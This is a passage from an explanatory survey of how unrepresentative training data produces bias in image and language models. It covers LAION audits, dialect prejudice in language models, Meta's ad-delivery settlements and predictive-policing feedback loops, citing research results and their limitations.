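The selection formula from earlier could explain the pattern. A Middle Eastern man at the scene of an attack is much more likely to end up in a web dataset than the same man eating breakfast. The audit also found that descriptions of Middle Eastern men were unusually likely to involve firearms and the military, while those of White men were more likely to involve ice hockey and ageing. But Girrbach and colleagues had no random sample of the world's people for comparison, so they could not separate selection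 effects from real differences in people's circumstances.

### Predicting a model's bias from its data

Girrbach and colleagues used the same labels to test how closely a model's gender bias follows its training data. They took words for people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", from two lists and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they took the pictures that showed only men or only women and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured how much closer the word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men in CLIP's representation, using a formula much like Steed and Caliskan's.

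With one point per word, they fitted a straight line:

predicted model bias = a + b × share of women in the data

The usual measure of fit is

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

R² is 1 if every point lies on the fitted line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average. For the longer list, with 2,261 words, R² was 0.71 when the test pictures came from LAION-400M itself, and 0.64 and 0.57 with two other collections. The general pattern held across 12 CLIP models, though the fit was weaker for the shorter list.

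The researchers also used two versions of Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, to produce up to 100 usable pictures for each word, and recorded how many showed women. R² was 0.64 and 0.63, although these versions had learned from parts of the larger LAION-5B dataset. Girrbach and colleagues say that overall, the counts linearly predict 60% to 70% of the gender bias.

This percentage describes how well the data predict which words lean towards men or women and by how much, relative to other words. It doesn't mean that balancing the data would remove 60% to 70% of the bias, since nobody retrained a model on balanced data. R² also doesn't measure whether a model exaggerates the gaps in its data. If a model doubled every gap, the points would still lie on a straight line and R² would be 1.

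The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White. Under-representation made the bias harder to study and may also have contributed to it.

The labels record how people look to a classifier, which may differ from how they identify, and they allow only two genders. The researchers compared the race labels with two people's judgements on a sample of 648 pictures. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement beyond chance was 0.64 between the labels and the people, and 0.65 between the two people. They often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

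The +206% figure is for one of these hard-to-judge groups, so its exact size is uncertain. The race classifier learned from pictures whose captions mentioned related countries and terms, and may have learned to use clothing or setting as clues. If it labelled some soldiers as Middle Eastern because they were in a desert, that would have inflated the figure.

Counts can also change with the choice of classifier. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) reports that men made up 57% to 61% of the people in the dataset according to one face classifier and more than 70% according to another. Both classifiers' results showed more men than women and a White majority, so the direction of an imbalance may be more reliable than its size.

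### Is the training method or the data to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that Clever Hans effects in unsupervised models come more from the training method than from the data. Girrbach and colleagues, who audited LAION-400M, put more weight on the data. The two teams disagree less than it seems, because they measured different things. Kauffmann and colleagues measured which parts of a picture make it similar to another, and how much accuracy falls when a misleading clue stops working. Girrbach and colleagues measured whether the words associated more with women in the data are also associated more with women in the model.

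Both explanations can be true at once. Faces and printed words help CLIP match pictures to captions, so it represents them strongly. The captions then determine which faces it associates with "criminal". Similarly, training on crops would make an angler a useful cue in almost any collection of pictures, but the model would associate anglers with salmon only if people often photographed the two together.

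Neither team varied the training data or the training method while holding the other fixed. CLIP was trained on a large collection of pictures from the web, while the SimCLR and Barlow Twins models were trained on ImageNet, so differences between them could come from the data as well as the method. The supervised model also had an advantage because its training labels included the trucks and fish in the test. The audit did not compare training methods.

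Comparisons of models trained on the same pictures give better evidence that the method matters. iGPT and SimCLRv2 both learned from ImageNet, but Steed and Caliskan found that iGPT placed light-skinned faces closer to pleasant pictures than it placed dark-skinned ones (d = 1.26), while SimCLRv2 did not (d = −0.19). *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) also reports that models with the same training data can have opposite biases. In *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022), models that learned by contrasting pictures had more and stronger biases in their deeper layers, while a model trained to recognise how far a picture had been rotated had fewer and weaker ones.

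The best evidence that training data influences bias comes from *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025). Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models, which were trained on a total of 26 datasets. The choice of dataset predicted the results best, and the type of network made no significant difference. But all 131 models learned by matching pictures to captions, so the comparison cannot show how much a different training task would change the results.

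Using a better sample to reduce discrimination can weaken a model's false link between a group and a word, but it may not stop the model from representing the group strongly.

### Do larger datasets help?

Training on a larger dataset does not always make a model less biased, though developers often hope it will. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared CLIP models trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B-en, an English dataset of 2 billion image-text pairs. The researchers had the models classify portraits using labels that included "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The share of Black women labelled "criminal" rose from 21% with the smaller dataset to 41% with the larger one. For Black men, the average score for "criminal" rose from 0.22 to 0.65. The datasets may differ in content as well as size, so this comparison cannot show that size caused the increases.

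Broader comparisons have produced different findings on whether larger datasets reduce bias. Ghate and colleagues found no significant effect of dataset size across their 131 models, though they note that Berg and colleagues (2022) had linked larger datasets to less bias in nine CLIP models. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models and found that larger datasets were associated with higher worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever subgroup a model handles worst.

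Sarridis and colleagues tested image models on two tasks. In the first, models had to identify whether celebrities in CelebA had blond hair. Results were usually worst for blond men, who are rare in the collection. In the second, UrbanCars, models had to tell city cars from country cars in artificial pictures where the background and a nearby object could both be misleading. The rank correlation between dataset size and worst-group accuracy was 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars.

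Making the model itself larger was much less reliable. In comparisons that changed only the model's size, larger models were better at ordinary recognition in 25 of 26 cases. On UrbanCars, their worst-group accuracy improved in 12 cases and fell in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 percentage points.

More data helps partly because it makes models better overall. Models trained on the smallest dataset, 13 million unfiltered pairs, recognised under 4% of ImageNet pictures, so they could hardly do well on any subgroup. In the same family of datasets, increasing the data from 1 billion to 12.8 billion pairs raised average worst-group accuracy from 53% to 82% for hair, but left it at about 61% for cars.

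Separating errors on rare cases from false links helps reconcile these findings. A larger dataset contains more blond men, which helps a model to recognise them. But more records gathered in the same way do not remove a false link, as with the credit file. If captions about crime go with Black faces too often in a small web sample, they will probably do so in a larger one. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) give further evidence that more data helps with rare cases. With 100 billion examples, scores barely rose on common Western-centred tests but improved more on tests of cultural diversity and less common languages.

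Choosing data carefully may matter more than having a lot of it, but the evidence is mixed on whether current filters help. Sarridis and colleagues report that models trained on one filtered dataset of about 2 billion pairs had an average worst-group accuracy of 79% on UrbanCars, against 54% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the comparison doesn't justify this because the two datasets were also used to train different types of model. In another of their comparisons, a dataset of about a billion pairs and its filtered counterpart both averaged 62% on UrbanCars, although filtering raised the figure for hair from 53% to 81%.

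Ghate and colleagues, by contrast, found more bias in models trained on filtered data, with the highest scores in models whose datasets a neural network had filtered for quality. However, their analysis combined tests of race, sex and age bias with harmless tests of whether models associate flowers with pleasantness more than insects, and musical instruments more than weapons. Better models tended to score higher on the harmless tests, which may explain part of the increase in measured bias.

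Filtering also selects which pictures a model is trained on. A common filter uses an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption fits its picture, then discards the pairs with low scores. Wang and colleagues found that such filters can reduce the cultural diversity of a dataset. If the CLIP model was trained on few pictures of a community's clothes, food or festivals, it may give accurate captions of them low scores, and the next model will be trained on even fewer.

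## What language models learn from unrepresentative text

Developers filter the web pages used to train language models, and these filters can remove text in a community's dialect, just as image filters can remove pictures of its clothes and festivals. A model trained on the remaining text will be worse at predicting ordinary sentences in that dialect. It may also link the dialect to stereotypes about its speakers, and training on more text in the dialect would not necessarily remove that link.

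### How next-word prediction weights a dialect

Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gave probability q to the word that actually follows, the penalty is −log q, which is close to 0 when q is close to 1 and grows as q falls. Training minimises the average penalty over all the words in the collection. If a dialect makes up 2% of them, this is

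average loss = 0.02 × average loss on the dialect + 0.98 × average loss on everything else

An improvement on everything else therefore counts 49 times as much as an equal improvement on the dialect.

Suppose that after a certain phrase, one word follows with probability 0.9 in the dialect and 0.01 elsewhere, and nothing in the phrase reveals the dialect. The loss is smallest when the model mixes the two probabilities in proportion to their shares of the text:

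0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.028

The model now assigns a low probability to a word that speakers of the dialect nearly always use, and therefore to their ordinary sentences. Whether this is sampling bias depends on the target population. If dialect speakers will write 10% of the text the system processes, a representative sample would have given the word a probability of 0.099. If they will write 2%, the model's estimate of 0.028 is accurate, though it still serves them badly.

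In a longer passage, a model can recognise a dialect quickly and adjust to it. By Bayes' rule, once the word has appeared, the chance that the writer is using the dialect rises from 2% to 65%, and the next word of the same kind gets a probability of about 59%. But recognising the dialect also makes it a proxy for ethnicity or class, and anything the training text associates with its speakers can affect the output.

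### Whose text the filters remove

Much of the web is spam, menus and repeated legal notices, so developers try to keep only "high-quality" pages. Some filters use a classifier to pick out pages that resemble a reference collection, such as Wikipedia and books. Others use perplexity, which is exp(average loss) and measures how improbable a text is under some model. The single word above has a perplexity of 1 / 0.028, or about 36, compared with 1.1 under a model of the dialect alone. A filter that discards high-perplexity pages would therefore tend to discard pages in the dialect, and a model trained on the remaining pages would give the dialect an even lower probability.

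Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt OpenAI's quality classifier for GPT-3 and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Scores also varied by topic, and opinion pieces entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food. The scores did not match other measures of quality, such as literary prizes or the factual reliability of news sources. All the schools had chosen the same website template, and the researchers had data on areas rather than on individual pupils, so the results may not hold for American teenagers in general.

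A larger study, *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), ran ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. Some of the filters detect whether a page is in English. When set to remove the lowest-scoring pages, one of these language detectors dropped pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, although another detector had already rated every page as probably English. Foreign names and passages in a second language lowered the scores. Filtering out the tenth of pages that scored lowest on a copy of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages.

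Some results did not favour people with more resources. The filters generally kept more pages by individuals than by organisations, and the researchers found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations did score lower, but the relationship was small.

The most direct evidence on dialect concerns African American English, a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to look for it in 12 training collections. It made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in most of them, and 0.0009% in one restricted to educational pages. Of 16 automatic filters, 13 were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American English. Two of the three exceptions compared pages with Wikipedia, so that method does not always disadvantage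 the dialect.

Blocklists are cruder, since they remove any page that contains a listed word. Counts from Deas and colleagues imply that the blocklist for C4, a widely used web collection, removed 37% of the documents labelled as African American English, compared with 8% of all documents. In the worked example, these rates would cut the dialect's share from 2% to about 1.4% and the word's probability from 0.028 to 0.022. The 37% is rough, because native speakers who checked a sample of the labelled documents found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names.

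Blocklists can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters on web sentences. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist of sexual terms used for C4 flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two students reviewed a sample of the flagged sentences and would have kept 88.5% of them.

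### What recent collections do about it

Developers have not agreed on whether to filter training text for quality. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) calls it an open question whether quality filters help, and lists three large collections built without them. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a compromise in which a quality classifier with an extremely low threshold removes only noisy text.

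Other developers have become stricter. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers scored pages by how well they suited school teaching, then kept the top 50% and later only the top 35%. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model whose developers still used the list of bad words associated with C4, but removed a text only if the proportion of such words was too high, which is less strict than deleting a page for one word.

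*Olmo 3* (2025) partly addresses the problem by sorting web pages into 24 topics, ranking them by quality within each topic, and then adjusting how much of each topic to use. Pages about home repairs are therefore ranked against one another rather than against news reports. But a dialect that scores low in every topic would still be underrepresented. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes current filtering as harming minority dialects.

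### From word associations to judgements of speakers

Early research on stereotypes in language models looked at single words. The word association test, which Caliskan and others published in 2017, compares the distances between words in a representation. It showed, for example, that names common among White Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were. Steed and Caliskan later adapted the test for images. Researchers still use it on text, and *BhashaKritika* (2025) reports an effect size of 1.43 for religious bias in Hindi web text and 1.14 in synthetic text generated from it. But the test works only with words that stand for a group, so it misses prejudice that a model shows only in response to a way of writing.

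Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, designed a test for this. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and paired each with a translation into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. For the paired tweets, the score of an adjective x is

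score(x) = average of log( P(x | dialect version) / P(x | standard version) )

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after the dialect version of a text and 0.2% after the standard one, the log ratio is 0.41. A positive log ratio means the model links the adjective more with the dialect. The researchers also used unpaired tweets, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things.

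"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" (2024) reports tests of 12 language models, the newest of which was GPT-4, on text in African American English and standard English. The adjectives that three older model families linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The models also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants convicted of murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court decides cases this way, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of any real harm.

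The researchers repeated the test with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with text containing random errors. They concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the stereotypes.

### Do newer models still do this?

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models in early 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in both varieties of English. All 19 labelled the dialect versions professional less often, by 77 percentage points on average. Whether a text is professional is partly a matter of social convention, so the answers about the writer are better evidence of how the models rate the person. All 19 labelled the writer of the dialect version hireable less often (by 31 points on average),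 and 16 labelled the writer intelligent less often (by 18 points). There were few texts, and they were full of dialect features, which probably made the gaps larger than they would be for everyday messages.

Language models may show more dialect bias when they compare people directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, the standard versions scored higher on positive traits. When a prompt contained both versions, the gaps mostly grew, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. Other versions of Llama, one of the three models, did not consistently show this increase. Using a model to rank job applicants is more like the side-by-side test than the separate one.

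### What training to follow instructions changes

After training a model to predict text, developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and on people's choices between pairs of answers. This changes the text that models produce about race. To compare GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, a successor trained on human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues took the adjectives that each model linked most strongly with African Americans and rated them from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

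| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt names the racial group | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the change in the top row was statistically significant. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than the use of feedback, so comparing the same model before and after feedback training is more informative. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with Llama 3 and Mistral in *Aligning to What?*. Associations with named racial groups shifted noticeably, while associations with the dialect stayed much the same under three training methods.

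However, Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. The experiment is therefore better evidence that such associations persist despite retraining than that every model has the same ones.

One likely reason is that the feedback rarely covers dialect. Hofmann and colleagues note that common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two varieties equally. The feedback may even add bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research that found reward models, the programs that score answers during this training, to be on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English.

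Törnberg's results suggest that developers correct the biases that are easiest to see. When the models judged biographies that differed only in the person's name, all 19 rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with White names, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suggests training overcorrected for a well-known bias, though the study did not test the models before that training. An auditor who only swapped names would have missed the dialect gap, which is a reason to search automatically for unlisted biases in hiring and lending.

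Training models to reduce the dialect gap has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained a Llama model to give each dialect tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for about half of the traits but grew for others, including intelligence. The results were less consistent when it compared them side by side.

### Skewed sample or faithful record of prejudice?

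When filters remove dialect text, the result is clearly sampling bias, because researchers can compare the collection before and after filtering. Models give dialect words a low probability because the dialect makes up a small share of the text, whether or not that share reflects how much people use the dialect. The models' harsh judgements of dialect speakers are harder to trace.

Under-representation alone explains these associations poorly. As with district D in the credit file, adding more dialect text at random would raise the dialect's share of the collection but not change how often words like "lazy" appear with it. Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of model sizes supports this, since larger models predicted African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

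Uneven selection among texts in African American English could create false associations, and C4 shows signs of such selection. Native speakers judged 51% of the texts with features of the dialect unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and others were from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. At least 12% of the documents labelled as African American English shared passages with hip-hop lyrics. Everyday conversation is scarce online, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources affects the dialect's representation more than the filters do.

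But a representative sample would contain prejudice too. Hofmann and colleagues trace the stereotypes to web text that includes mockery of the dialect, and find that they most resemble the views Americans reported in the 1930s. If such mockery is common in what people write, weighting the sample to match the population would preserve it. To separate the effect of sampling from that of prejudice in the population, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models from scratch on different selections of dialect text. Barnhart and colleagues came closest when they further trained Llama 3 on 74,806 examples translated into the dialect. The old pattern persisted, but GPT-3.5 had written the translations, and Llama 3 had already learned from ordinary web text.

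## From a learned pattern to a decision about people

A language model that rates dialect speakers as less hireable harms nobody until an employer uses its ratings. There are usually several steps between a skewed sample and a refused job or flat, and different people, often in different organisations, control them. Each step can preserve, weaken or worsen a false pattern.

### From the sample to the action

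In the credit file described earlier, district D appears to have a high share of people with unpaid bills, although its true share is the same as everywhere else. A letting company might use this file to screen tenants.

| Step | Who makes a choice | What could stop the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | The credit agency decides whose records to keep | Comparing the file with the whole town, and weighting it |
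| Learned pattern | An analyst picks the columns, the method and the number of clusters | Looking at what sets each cluster apart |
| Downstream system | A developer turns the clusters into a tenant score | Testing the score on people who aren't in the file |
| Threshold | A manager picks the score above which the company refuses people | Counting who would fall on each side |
| Action | Letting agents refuse applicants or ask them for more evidence | Giving reasons and allowing appeals |
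| New data | The company decides which results to record | Accepting some high-scoring applicants at random and recording whether they pay |

Testing the score on the file itself would not help, because the file contains the same false link, so the score would look accurate. Researchers likewise noticed the false alarms on chest X-rays only when they compared sources.

The manager's threshold determines whether the false link affects anyone. If the score is the rate of unpaid bills in the applicant's part of town, it is 52.6% for D and 18.2% elsewhere. The company then refuses nobody at a threshold of 60%, but at 30% it refuses every applicant from D and no one else. A trial run can reveal this kind of problem before full use, as happened with a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam.

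The choice of action also matters, because asking for an extra reference does much less harm than refusing someone a home. A mistaken refusal is also hard to detect, because the company never learns whether the person would have paid.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

The letting company could delete ethnicity from its data, along with any column closely correlated with it. This can still fail, because columns that are harmless on their own may reveal a person's ethnicity when a program combines them.

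Suppose a supermarket wants to decide which of 400 customers get store credit. It knows only which branch they use and whether they shop in the morning or the evening. Half of the customers belong to a minority. In the north, most minority customers work during the day and shop in the evening. In the south, most of them work at night and shop in the morning.

| | Minority customers | Other customers |
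| --- | --- | --- |
| North, morning | 10 | 90 |
| North, evening | 90 | 10 |
| South, morning | 90 | 10 |
| South, evening | 10 | 90 |

Each branch has 100 minority customers and 100 others, and so does each time of day, so neither column correlates with minority membership. But together the two columns predict it correctly for 90% of customers. A clustering program set to find four clusters would probably return the four rows of the table. If the shop then refused credit to the second and third clusters, 10% of minority customers would get credit and 90% of the others would, a disparate impact ratio of 0.11.

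Real data are rarely this neat, but a company with thousands of columns has a huge number of combinations to check. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, criticise a rule proposed by the US housing department in 2019 that would have let a company defend a predictive model by showing that its inputs did not rely on close proxies for protected attributes. A reviewer who checked the supermarket's columns one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

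### Facebook's similar audiences

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool let an advertiser upload a list of people, such as its current customers, and returned a much larger audience who shared "common qualities" with them. The advertiser did not say which qualities mattered, so the list worked like a sample, and any skew in it could become part of the learned pattern.

Fair-housing groups sued Facebook in 2018. In a settlement the next year, Facebook agreed to use a modified tool, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, job and credit ads. The tool ignored eight profile fields, including age, gender, religious views and zip code.

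Sapiezynski and colleagues tested whether modifying the tool made a difference. They uploaded lists of 10,000 voters whose sex they knew from public records, used both the original and the modified tool to build an audience from each list, and showed both audiences the same ad for a search engine. When the list contained only women, 96.1% of ad deliveries went to women with the original tool and 91.2% with the modified one.

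Facebook did not report race, so the researchers measured how much the audiences overlapped with large lists of Black and white voters in North Carolina. A Special Ad audience built from Black voters included about 62% of the reachable people on the Black list and 12% of those on the white list. The original tool's figures were 61% and 16%, so the new tool had not removed the skew. But most members of these audiences were on neither list, and their race is unknown.

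The researchers also acted as an employer looking for people similar to its staff, using a list of Facebook employees. When they showed a job ad to the resulting audience, 88% of deliveries went to men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. An employer could use the modified tool to avoid discrimination and still get this result.

An ad can be delivered unevenly even when its audience is balanced, because another algorithm chooses which members see it. When the researchers showed two job ads to the same audience, 72% of deliveries for the supermarket ad went to women, and 66% of deliveries for the artificial intelligence ad went to men.

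### What the 2022 settlement changed

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, over housing ads and announced a settlement the same day. According to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. It alleged that Meta's algorithms considered race, religion and sex when they looked for similar people. The announcement doesn't distinguish between the original and modified tools, so it is unclear how far this allegation applied to the modified version. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on the allegations.

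Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads. It also built the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which works at a later step. VRS changes which members of an advertiser's chosen audience see the ad, rather than looking for similar people.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. For each group, Meta calculates an eligible ratio, which is the group's share of all the ads of any kind that the audience saw in the past 30 days. It compares this with the group's share of the views of the ad in question:

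variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − actual share of views|

If men and women each make up 50% of an ad's eligible audience, but women account for 60% of its views, the variance is 10%. To reduce it, VRS raises or lowers the advertiser's bid in the automatic auctions that decide which ad a user sees. VRS relies on estimates of race, which Meta makes from surnames and zip codes, whereas simpler remedies are designed to ignore race.

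The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* set out the main targets in January 2023, with court oversight to run until June 27, 2026. A consultancy, Guidehouse, checks Meta's results. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reported that Meta met every target from May to August 2024. For housing ads with more than 1,000 views, the results were:

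| Requirement | Target share of ads | Share that met it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance by sex at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and pays, calculated these figures from totals that Meta supplied. Imana and colleagues ran a more independent test by buying 36 pairs of identical ads, with VRS applied to one ad in each pair. In the 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, the variance was above 10% for every ad without VRS. With VRS, it was below 10% for every ad and below 5% for 15 of them. The researchers had to estimate the eligible ratios by averaging the results of the VRS ads, which probably made VRS look somewhat better than it was.

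However, ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more for each person reached. In four of six tests with a hair-product ad, both of the groups compared saw less of the ad. The researchers found that another method, which splits the advertiser's budget, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than VRS, so these losses were avoidable.

Meta could also meet the targets without giving people equal access. If 100 men each see a housing ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women have equal shares of the views. Small and large ads also count equally toward the targets. In a sample of political ads, leaving out the largest 19% would have exempted 79% of all views, although 81% of ads would still have complied. Imana and colleagues did not show that Meta does this with housing ads.

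Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, where it seems to have much less effect. When the researchers labelled their hair-product ad as a housing ad, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. The share was 55% to 60% when they labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 60% to 65% without VRS.

### Patrols that follow their own records

An action can also distort the next sample. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same crime rate, but police records list 60 incidents in the North and 40 in the South because officers used to patrol the North more. Each patrol has a 10% chance of finding an incident in either district.

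If the police divide the next 100 patrols in proportion to the record, they send 60 to the North and 40 to the South. On average they find 6 incidents in the North and 4 in the South, which makes the record 66 to 44. The North's share is still 60%, so the new data don't correct the error, even though each new entry is accurate.

If the police send all 100 patrols to the district with more recorded crime, they find about 10 incidents each round in the North and none in the South. After 10 rounds the record is 160 incidents to 40, so the North's share is 80%. After 100 rounds the record is 1,060 to 40, or 96%, and the North's share keeps rising towards 100%.

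Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the proportional rule with an urn in which each ball is a recorded incident, coloured by district. The police draw a ball to decide where to patrol, put it back, and add another of the same colour if they find an incident. When the crime rates are equal, each colour's long-run share is random, and its distribution depends only on the starting numbers. If the urn starts with 60 balls for the North and 40 for the other district, the North's long-run share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. It ends below 50%, the North's true share of crime, only about 2% of the time.

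The proportional rule works even worse when crime rates differ slightly. If patrols find an incident 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the second eventually gets nearly all the patrols. The researchers simulated this with an urn model, using estimated rates of drug use in two districts of Oakland, California. The district with the higher rate should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share moved towards 100%. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the effect but didn't remove it, even on the generous assumption that residents report crime equally well everywhere.

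One remedy is to discard more of the records from places with more patrols. If the North gets 60% of patrols, the police keep each record from the North with a probability of 40% and each one from the South with a probability of 60%. If they record 6 new incidents in the North and 4 in the South, they keep 2.4 from each on average. This is a form of importance weighting, and it is practical here because the police know their patrol schedule and therefore the selection rates. It can't work if the South gets no patrols.

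Simple hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crime is densest, can create the same loop. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Predictive systems were more accurate than ordinary hot-spot policing and less biased on average, but their bias grew faster, so they might become more biased than hot-spot policing over a longer period. In some simulations the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, unlike in an earlier study of Oakland. An auditor therefore can't assume which group a feedback loop will harm.

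### Tracing sampling bias into predictions

A downstream model can inherit a sampling error in full. In *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues (2023) studied uneven selection that multiplies the odds of an outcome within a subgroup by a factor Δ. District D's records were distorted in this way, with a Δ of 10. They proved that a model capable of learning the true pattern will predict the distorted probability instead if it has enough training data.

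They also showed when an auditor can detect the error with Bias Scan, a program that searches combinations of features for the subgroup whose risk a model overestimates most clearly. With enough data, Bias Scan can detect any Δ above 1. But the auditor needs test data without the sampling bias, which organisations often lack.

The researchers tested the theory on records of 7,214 defendants in Florida. They oversampled reoffenders among women, or only among white women, and trained two kinds of model to predict rearrest. The results mostly matched the theory, except with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. It could not represent a bias against white women specifically, so it spread a weaker bias over all women and all white people. The choice of downstream model can therefore change who is harmed.

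Their other test used 760,489 stops by New York police between 2008 and 2012, all on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The researchers used the location and circumstances of each stop to estimate the chance of finding a weapon. Stops with a chance of at least 10% made up 4.8% of the total but accounted for 46% of the weapons found. If the police had made only those stops, the share of stopped people who were neither Black nor Hispanic would have risen from 9% to 23%.

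The researchers then trained a model on all kinds of stops to predict whether a stopped person was Black, and tested it on the high-probability stops alone. According to Bias Scan, the model overestimated the probability that a person was Black most clearly for people under 70 stopped in any borough except the Bronx. In that subgroup, the odds that a stopped person was Black were about 2.7 times as high in the full data as in the high-probability stops.

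This is good evidence that a model learns the skew in police stops, but weaker evidence that Bias Scan finds the right people. Nobody knew the true subgroup, so the researchers used the program's own answer in its place. The high-probability stops are also an imperfect standard, since they still depend on where officers chose to patrol.

### Does a biased representation mean biased decisions?

Bias measured in a representation may not predict bias in the decisions based on it, although many researchers assume it does. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) tested this assumption on word representations created with varying amounts of bias. It compared their scores on the word association test with gaps in how well applications worked for different groups, and the two measures usually did not rise and fall together.

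Later results are mixed. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) lists six studies, including that one, that found no correlation between a model's bias before and after developers trained it further for a particular task. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) cites a 2021 study that found a link, and found that reducing bias in the original model could make the final system fairer.

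Further training may change or override the original associations. The tests may also measure different things, since a link between women and family words does not necessarily predict errors about nurses and engineers. To deal with this mismatch, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) took the words for both measures from the same dataset.

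The newest evidence suggests a stronger link when people prompt a language model without training it further. The 2024 study of gender bias found a strong correlation between a model's original bias and its bias on prompted tasks, even when the prompt included an instruction to be fair. Giving the model 3 to 30 examples made no significant difference. *Bias after Prompting* also found that bias can carry over to prompted tasks, using the same kind of measure for the original bias and the prompted bias. Carry-over is plausible because a prompt leaves the trained model unchanged, but using similar measures may make the correlation stronger than it would be with real decisions.

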